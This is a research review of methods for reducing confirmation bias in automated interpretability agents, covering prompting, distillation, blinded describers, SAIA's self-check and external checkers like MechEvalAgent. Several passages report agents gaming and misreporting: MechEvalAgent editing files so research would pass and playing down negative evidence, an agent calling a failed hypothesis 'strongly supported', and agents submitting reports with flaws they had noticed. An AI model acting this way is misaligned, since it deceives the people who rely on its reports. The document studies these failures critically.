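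The table averages the results over the six models with thinking mode and the five without it.

| Instructions | Success, thinking | I:C ratio, thinking | Success, no thinking | I:C ratio, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wason's only | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The rise from 42% to 56% that Jhaveri and colleagues report therefore applies to thinking models. Without thinking mode, the dual-goal instructions lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%. It found the rule only in games where its first guess was right, so its tests did not help it find the rule.

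More negative testing is probably only part of the reason the instructions helped. Dual-goal raised the thinking models' ratio about twice as much as think-in-opposites did, but the two instructions raised success by nearly the same amount. With think-in-opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Most of the models also wrote more before answering, and Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much under dual-goal. A control prompt that asked for longer thought without mentioning opposites would show how much of the gain came from the extra thinking.

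Think-in-opposites also helped thinking models in the Blicket test, where the player works out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 86%, and the other four models gained between 2 and 11 points. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.33 and its success rate fell from 64% to 56%.

Nobody appears to have tried either set of instructions on an interpretability agent. A dog has no obvious opposite, as an odd number does, so an agent could follow the instruction to test opposites by replacing a large dog with a small one, or a dog at noon with a dog at night, and never test a picture without a dog. It might do better on the leash neuron, because the opposite of a leashed dog is a dog without a leash. Dual-goal instructions would make the agent describe what the neuron ignores, which gives it a reason to test pictures without dogs,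 but it would still have to think of testing cars.

### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without special instructions. A teacher model played 1,600 games with the think-in-opposites prompt, which produced 72,000 examples of a game so far and the test that the teacher proposed next. The student saw the same games with the ordinary prompt and learned to reproduce the teacher's response, including its reasoning. Training minimises

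L(θ) = −E[Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)],

where x is the game so far, yᵢ is the i-th token of the teacher's response and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to it. The researchers kept games that the teacher failed to solve, because they wanted to teach how to test rather than how to guess the rule.

A model trained on its own prompted games did about as well on new rules as it had with the prompt. The largest gain came when Qwen3-8B learned from the prompted Qwen3-32B, which nearly tripled the smaller model's success rate and more than doubled its ratio. Training on number games also improved results in the Blicket test, though less than putting the instruction in the Blicket prompt did.

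The most distant test was competition mathematics. Each model tried a problem, and if its answer was wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times.

| Model | Problem set | Before training | After training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 33% | 60% | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B | Beyond AIME | 30% | 40% | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 73% | 80% | 0.69 |
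| Qwen3-32B | Beyond AIME | 52% | 54% | 0.75 |

The first p-value corresponds to ten problems that only the trained copy solved and two that only the original solved. This is encouraging, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The larger model's gains could easily be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on number games without the opposites prompt, so the improvement might come from extra training on long reasoning in general.

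These models were told that their answers were wrong. An interpretability agent that settles on the answer "dog" gets no such message, so the mathematics result is better evidence about how a model responds to correction than about whether it will look for its own mistake.

### Hiding the hypothesis from whoever reads the results

Rott Shaham and colleagues tried to correct a later step, in which MAIA interprets its results. They gave MAIA two tools that send images to a new instance of GPT-4V without any record of the earlier experiments. One tool describes the highlighted part of each image, and the other summarises what several images have in common.

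Suppose MAIA's working hypothesis is that a neuron responds to dogs, and a street scene without a dog gives a high activation. MAIA might mistake a dark patch on the pavement for a dog. A separate instance that hasn't been given the hypothesis has no reason to make that mistake, and may report only a car's wheel and door. The agent should also withhold the picture titles from that instance, because in MAIA's documentation they are often the prompts that the agent wrote, which could reveal the hypothesis.

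MAIA decides which pictures to generate, what their descriptions imply, and when to stop. The fresh instance that describes the pictures has no influence on which ones are generated. If MAIA generates twelve pictures of dogs, the instance will accurately describe twelve pictures of dogs.

The describer is optional, and Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used it when earlier hypotheses had failed or when images were complicated. An agent that has accepted a wrong hypothesis is less likely to use it, although that is when a second opinion would be most useful.

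MIT CSAIL presents the describer as a way to reduce confirmation bias, but nobody has isolated its effect. Rott Shaham and colleagues removed the exemplars in one experiment, removed the image generator in another, and tried a better generator in a third, but they never removed the describer. The compact list of tools in *AnyBottle* doesn't include a describer. This shows that a MAIA-style agent can run without one, but not what the agent loses. An experiment could give the same pictures and activations to three agents, one that interprets the pictures itself, one with a describer that doesn't know the hypothesis, and one with a describer that does. If blinding matters, the second agent should give up false hypotheses more often than the third.

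### Requiring rivals and negative tests

A designer can build negative tests into the procedure instead of advising the agent to run them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that does this, InterpAgent, which explains features of language models. InterpAgent keeps several competing hypotheses. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, which fixes the I:C ratio at 1.

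The system then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, such as how well another model can use a hypothesis to pick out the activating texts, and averages the ranks. It revises the hypotheses based on their weakest measures and repeats the process. It can stop early only if the best hypothesis has stayed the same, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new negative tests have revealed no more counterexamples. If two different hypotheses have similar support, it reports both, which is the right result for a "dog OR car" neuron.

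In one example, the one-shot label for a feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the best hypotheses all mentioned informal French, which the one-shot label did not include.

The overall numbers are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original label with up to four refined ones and counted how often a refined label ranked first.

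| Model | Features | Original label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 83% |

If all five labels were equally good and only noise separated them, one of the four refined labels would still score highest 80% of the time. The rates for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and the rate for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The fair benchmark may be lower than 80%, because four near-copies of one label have fewer real chances to win than four different labels. Comparing the original label directly with the final one would avoid this problem. These features also have no planted ground truth, so a win means only that a label did better on InterpAgent's own measures.

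Matched negative tests can still miss a second concept that a feature responds to. If the hypothesis is "dog", a well-matched negative test might be a text about a cat or a wolf, which would rule out "animal" but wouldn't reveal that the feature also responds to cars.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their Claude Haiku 4.5 agent similar tests but didn't require it to use them. The tests could work well when the agent used them. For example, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature, and learned that the feature was about recorded evidence. But as the researchers revised the agent's instructions to raise its automatic score, its answers became more like those of Delphi, the one-shot tool, because the score rewarded that style.

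On the 27 features where the agent and Delphi both scored above 80%, human experts got only 67.6%, even though they had written their explanations to cover the exceptions. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. An agent gains little under such a score by looking for counterexamples. Having the agent save its observations and reread them before answering was an easy change that consistently improved its explanations, though Parkhamchuk and Payne don't say by how much.

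### Testing the conclusion before accepting it

The best evidence on planted targets comes from SAIA, a successor to MAIA that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 130 image recognisers, each with a planted dependence on something other than the object itself. One, for instance, recognised birds but gave much lower scores when the background wasn't a beach.

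SAIA first investigates much as MAIA does. When it reaches a conclusion, the procedure continues:

1. A separate model instance writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty show the object.
2. An image generator makes the pictures, and the target scores them.
3. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, SAIA accepts the conclusion.
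4. Otherwise SAIA sees the results, along with ten exemplars, and starts a new investigation. Its old conclusion now appears as the proposal of "a fellow scientist".

The last step may reduce the influence of an earlier answer, which Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma. Li and colleagues didn't test the wording separately, so how much it contributed is unknown. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, with a maximum of ten.

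SAIA's conclusions predicted the targets' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same model and tools. This measure favours SAIA because it is nearly the same as the check SAIA must pass before stopping. SAIA's advantage was smaller in a separate comparison, where GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the planted truth. For strong dependences, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on which alternative it was compared with, where 50% would mean no preference.

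Li and colleagues planted two attributes in each of ten more recognisers. Five required both attributes for a full score, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five required only one, such as a bench that was wooden or on a beach.

| Planted rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Both required | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
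| Either sufficient | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either sufficient | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap in the first pair of rows is worth taking seriously even with five targets, because a gap that large would arise only about 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. The second pair, whose targets resemble a "dog OR car" neuron, shows no clear improvement.

The check works better when both attributes are required. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches" and the target also requires a beach, most of the ten pictures that should score high will score low, and the conclusion fails. If either attribute is sufficient, all ten will score high, and the error can appear only among the pictures that should score low, and only if one of those metal or stone benches happens to be on a beach.

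Even then, the average may hide a counterexample. Suppose nine of the pictures without a wooden bench score 0.1 and the one on a beach scores 0.9. Their average is 0.18, still far below the 0.9 for pictures with wooden benches, so SAIA could accept its conclusion despite the beach picture. A stricter rule would make the agent explain every picture on the wrong side of the threshold before stopping. Li and colleagues instead suggest a tree-like search that keeps looking for attributes after finding the first.

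SAIA handled faulty tools fairly well. When the researchers replaced half of its image prompts with empty text, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. But it needed more rounds to explain a tie recogniser that depended on the wearer being a man when the image generator tended to draw men, because nearly every picture then fitted the simpler hypothesis that the recogniser responded to ties.

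### Running the agent several times

If every run of Anthropic's investigator had the same 13% chance of success, at least one of ten independent runs would succeed about 75% of the time, as estimated earlier. Equal chances are unlikely across many targets, because agents built on the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same targets. The table shows three ways single runs could average 13%, and how often at least one of several runs would then succeed.

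| How success is spread over targets | 1 run | 4 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% chance on every target | 13% | 43% | 75% |
| 26% chance on half the targets, none on the rest | 13% | 35% | 48% |
| Certain on 13% of targets, none on the rest | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Repeated runs can correct for bad luck, such as an unhelpful first test, but not for a bias that every run shares. For example, if the agent doesn't consider cars in any run, it will answer "dog" in all of them.

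Pooling also requires a way to recognise the right answer. If 60% of runs answer "dog" and 13% give the correct answer, "dog OR car", ten runs will typically produce six votes for the first and one for the second, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. It would be better to look for a test whose result depends on which answer is right. Here, one picture of a car without a dog would be enough. Used this way, pooling can give an agent rival hypotheses that it didn't think of itself, much as FIND's exemplars gave agents better starting points.

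Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a pool of this kind, running ten MAIA-style agents on each target and keeping the conclusion that best predicted the target's scores. SAIA still did better. Most SAIA runs took only two to four rounds, so checking and revising one conclusion seems to have been more productive than starting over ten times. All ten agents in the pool had the same model, tools and instructions, though. Pools with different models or starting exemplars might share fewer mistakes, but that comparison has not yet been published.

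### Checking the work from outside

An independent checker can examine an investigation after the agent has finished. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a checker for interpretability research. It runs on Claude Code and works through a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code runs and whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. One agent repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, so that it can't copy the results, and another compares its findings with the original ones. A third tests whether the findings hold on new data or a new model.

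Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Human experts found 87 failures in them. It found 67 of these and reported 51 others. In one case, an agent was supposed to show that a small circuit could reproduce the whole model's performance. The circuit retained −4.2% of that performance, but the agent wrote that its hypothesis was "strongly supported". In another, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

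MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the questions when it could run the code. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could read only the report or could see the code but not run it. An agent's own account of its experiments is therefore a poor basis for judging them.

The count of 51 additional failures probably overstates MechEvalAgent's advantage over human readers a little. MechEvalAgent checked each piece of research three times and recorded a failure if any check found one, while only one person read each piece. MechEvalAgent itself also showed an optimistic bias in early runs, when it sometimes played down negative evidence or edited the files so that a piece of research would pass. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated this behavior.

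MechEvalAgent is suited to catching neglected counterexamples, because the contradictory results are in the files it checks. One-sided testing is harder for it to catch. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, but an agent tests it only on fifty examples of dogs and reports that it responds to dogs, the code runs, the results repeat and the evidence supports the claim. The trial on new data could expose the error, but only if that data included a car.

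In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that its experimenting agents were "biased toward optimism". They presented weak results as meaningful and accepted suspiciously perfect ones that came from bugs. They also had no clear signal for when an experiment was complete or when to accept a negative result.

Goodfire has tried critics that review an experiment after it ends and critics that watch it in progress and step in when the agent takes a shortcut. A critic can also run on a different model from the agent, as when GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire gives examples but no error rates with and without a critic, so we know that critics can catch mistakes but not how often they do.

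A critic can help only if the agent has to act on what the critic finds. The agents in the AutoResearch audit usually delivered their reports with serious flaws that they had already noticed. A designer could prevent this by not letting the agent submit a final answer until it has run the test the critic asked for. The critic would then need to request a specific experiment, such as "test a car without a dog", rather than give a general warning about bias.

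### Scoring each step separately

Most of these studies measure whether the final answer improved, which makes it hard to tell what a remedy changed. With planted neurons, researchers could measure this more exactly by writing the first part of an investigation themselves, using pictures they had checked by hand, and asking the agent only for its next move. Every agent would then see the same evidence, and a poor early test couldn't affect the later scores.

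**Test choice.** The agent has seen several leashed dogs and holds the hypothesis "dog". It chooses its next picture from a fixed menu, and the agent's score is that picture's expected information gain divided by the highest gain on the menu. With the four hypotheses used earlier, another leashed dog scores 0 and a horse beside a car scores 1. Unlike the I:C ratio, this measure gives credit for a positive test that could refute the hypothesis. Half the runs would list the four hypotheses in the agent's notes, to show whether the agent has trouble thinking of rivals or choosing between them.

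**Response to counterexamples.** The next result is either a counterexample, such as a car that strongly activates the neuron, or an ordinary result that fits "dog". The score is

P(agent revises or retests | counterexample) − P(agent revises or retests | ordinary result).

An agent scores 0 if it never changes its mind or if it changes its mind after every result. Retesting counts because doubting one surprising result is reasonable.

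**Stopping.** The agent sees one of two histories that differ only in the last test. In one history a single hypothesis remains, and in the other "dog" and "dog OR car" both still fit. The score is how often the agent answers in the first case minus how often it answers in the second. Liu and colleagues used similar pairs of conversations to train CaRT.

The targets should include "dog OR car", the leash neuron and a plain "dog" neuron, so that an agent can't do well by always rejecting its first idea. About 120 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in premature answers from 30% to 15%. Complete runs on the same neurons would then show whether agents with better scores also produce better labels.

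Each remedy should have a different effect. Think-in-opposites should raise the score for test choice. A blind describer should raise only the score for counterexamples, and if it also raised the score for test choice, it would be doing more than removing bias from the reading of pictures. A rule like InterpAgent's, which makes the agent look for new counterexamples before it answers, should mainly improve stopping.
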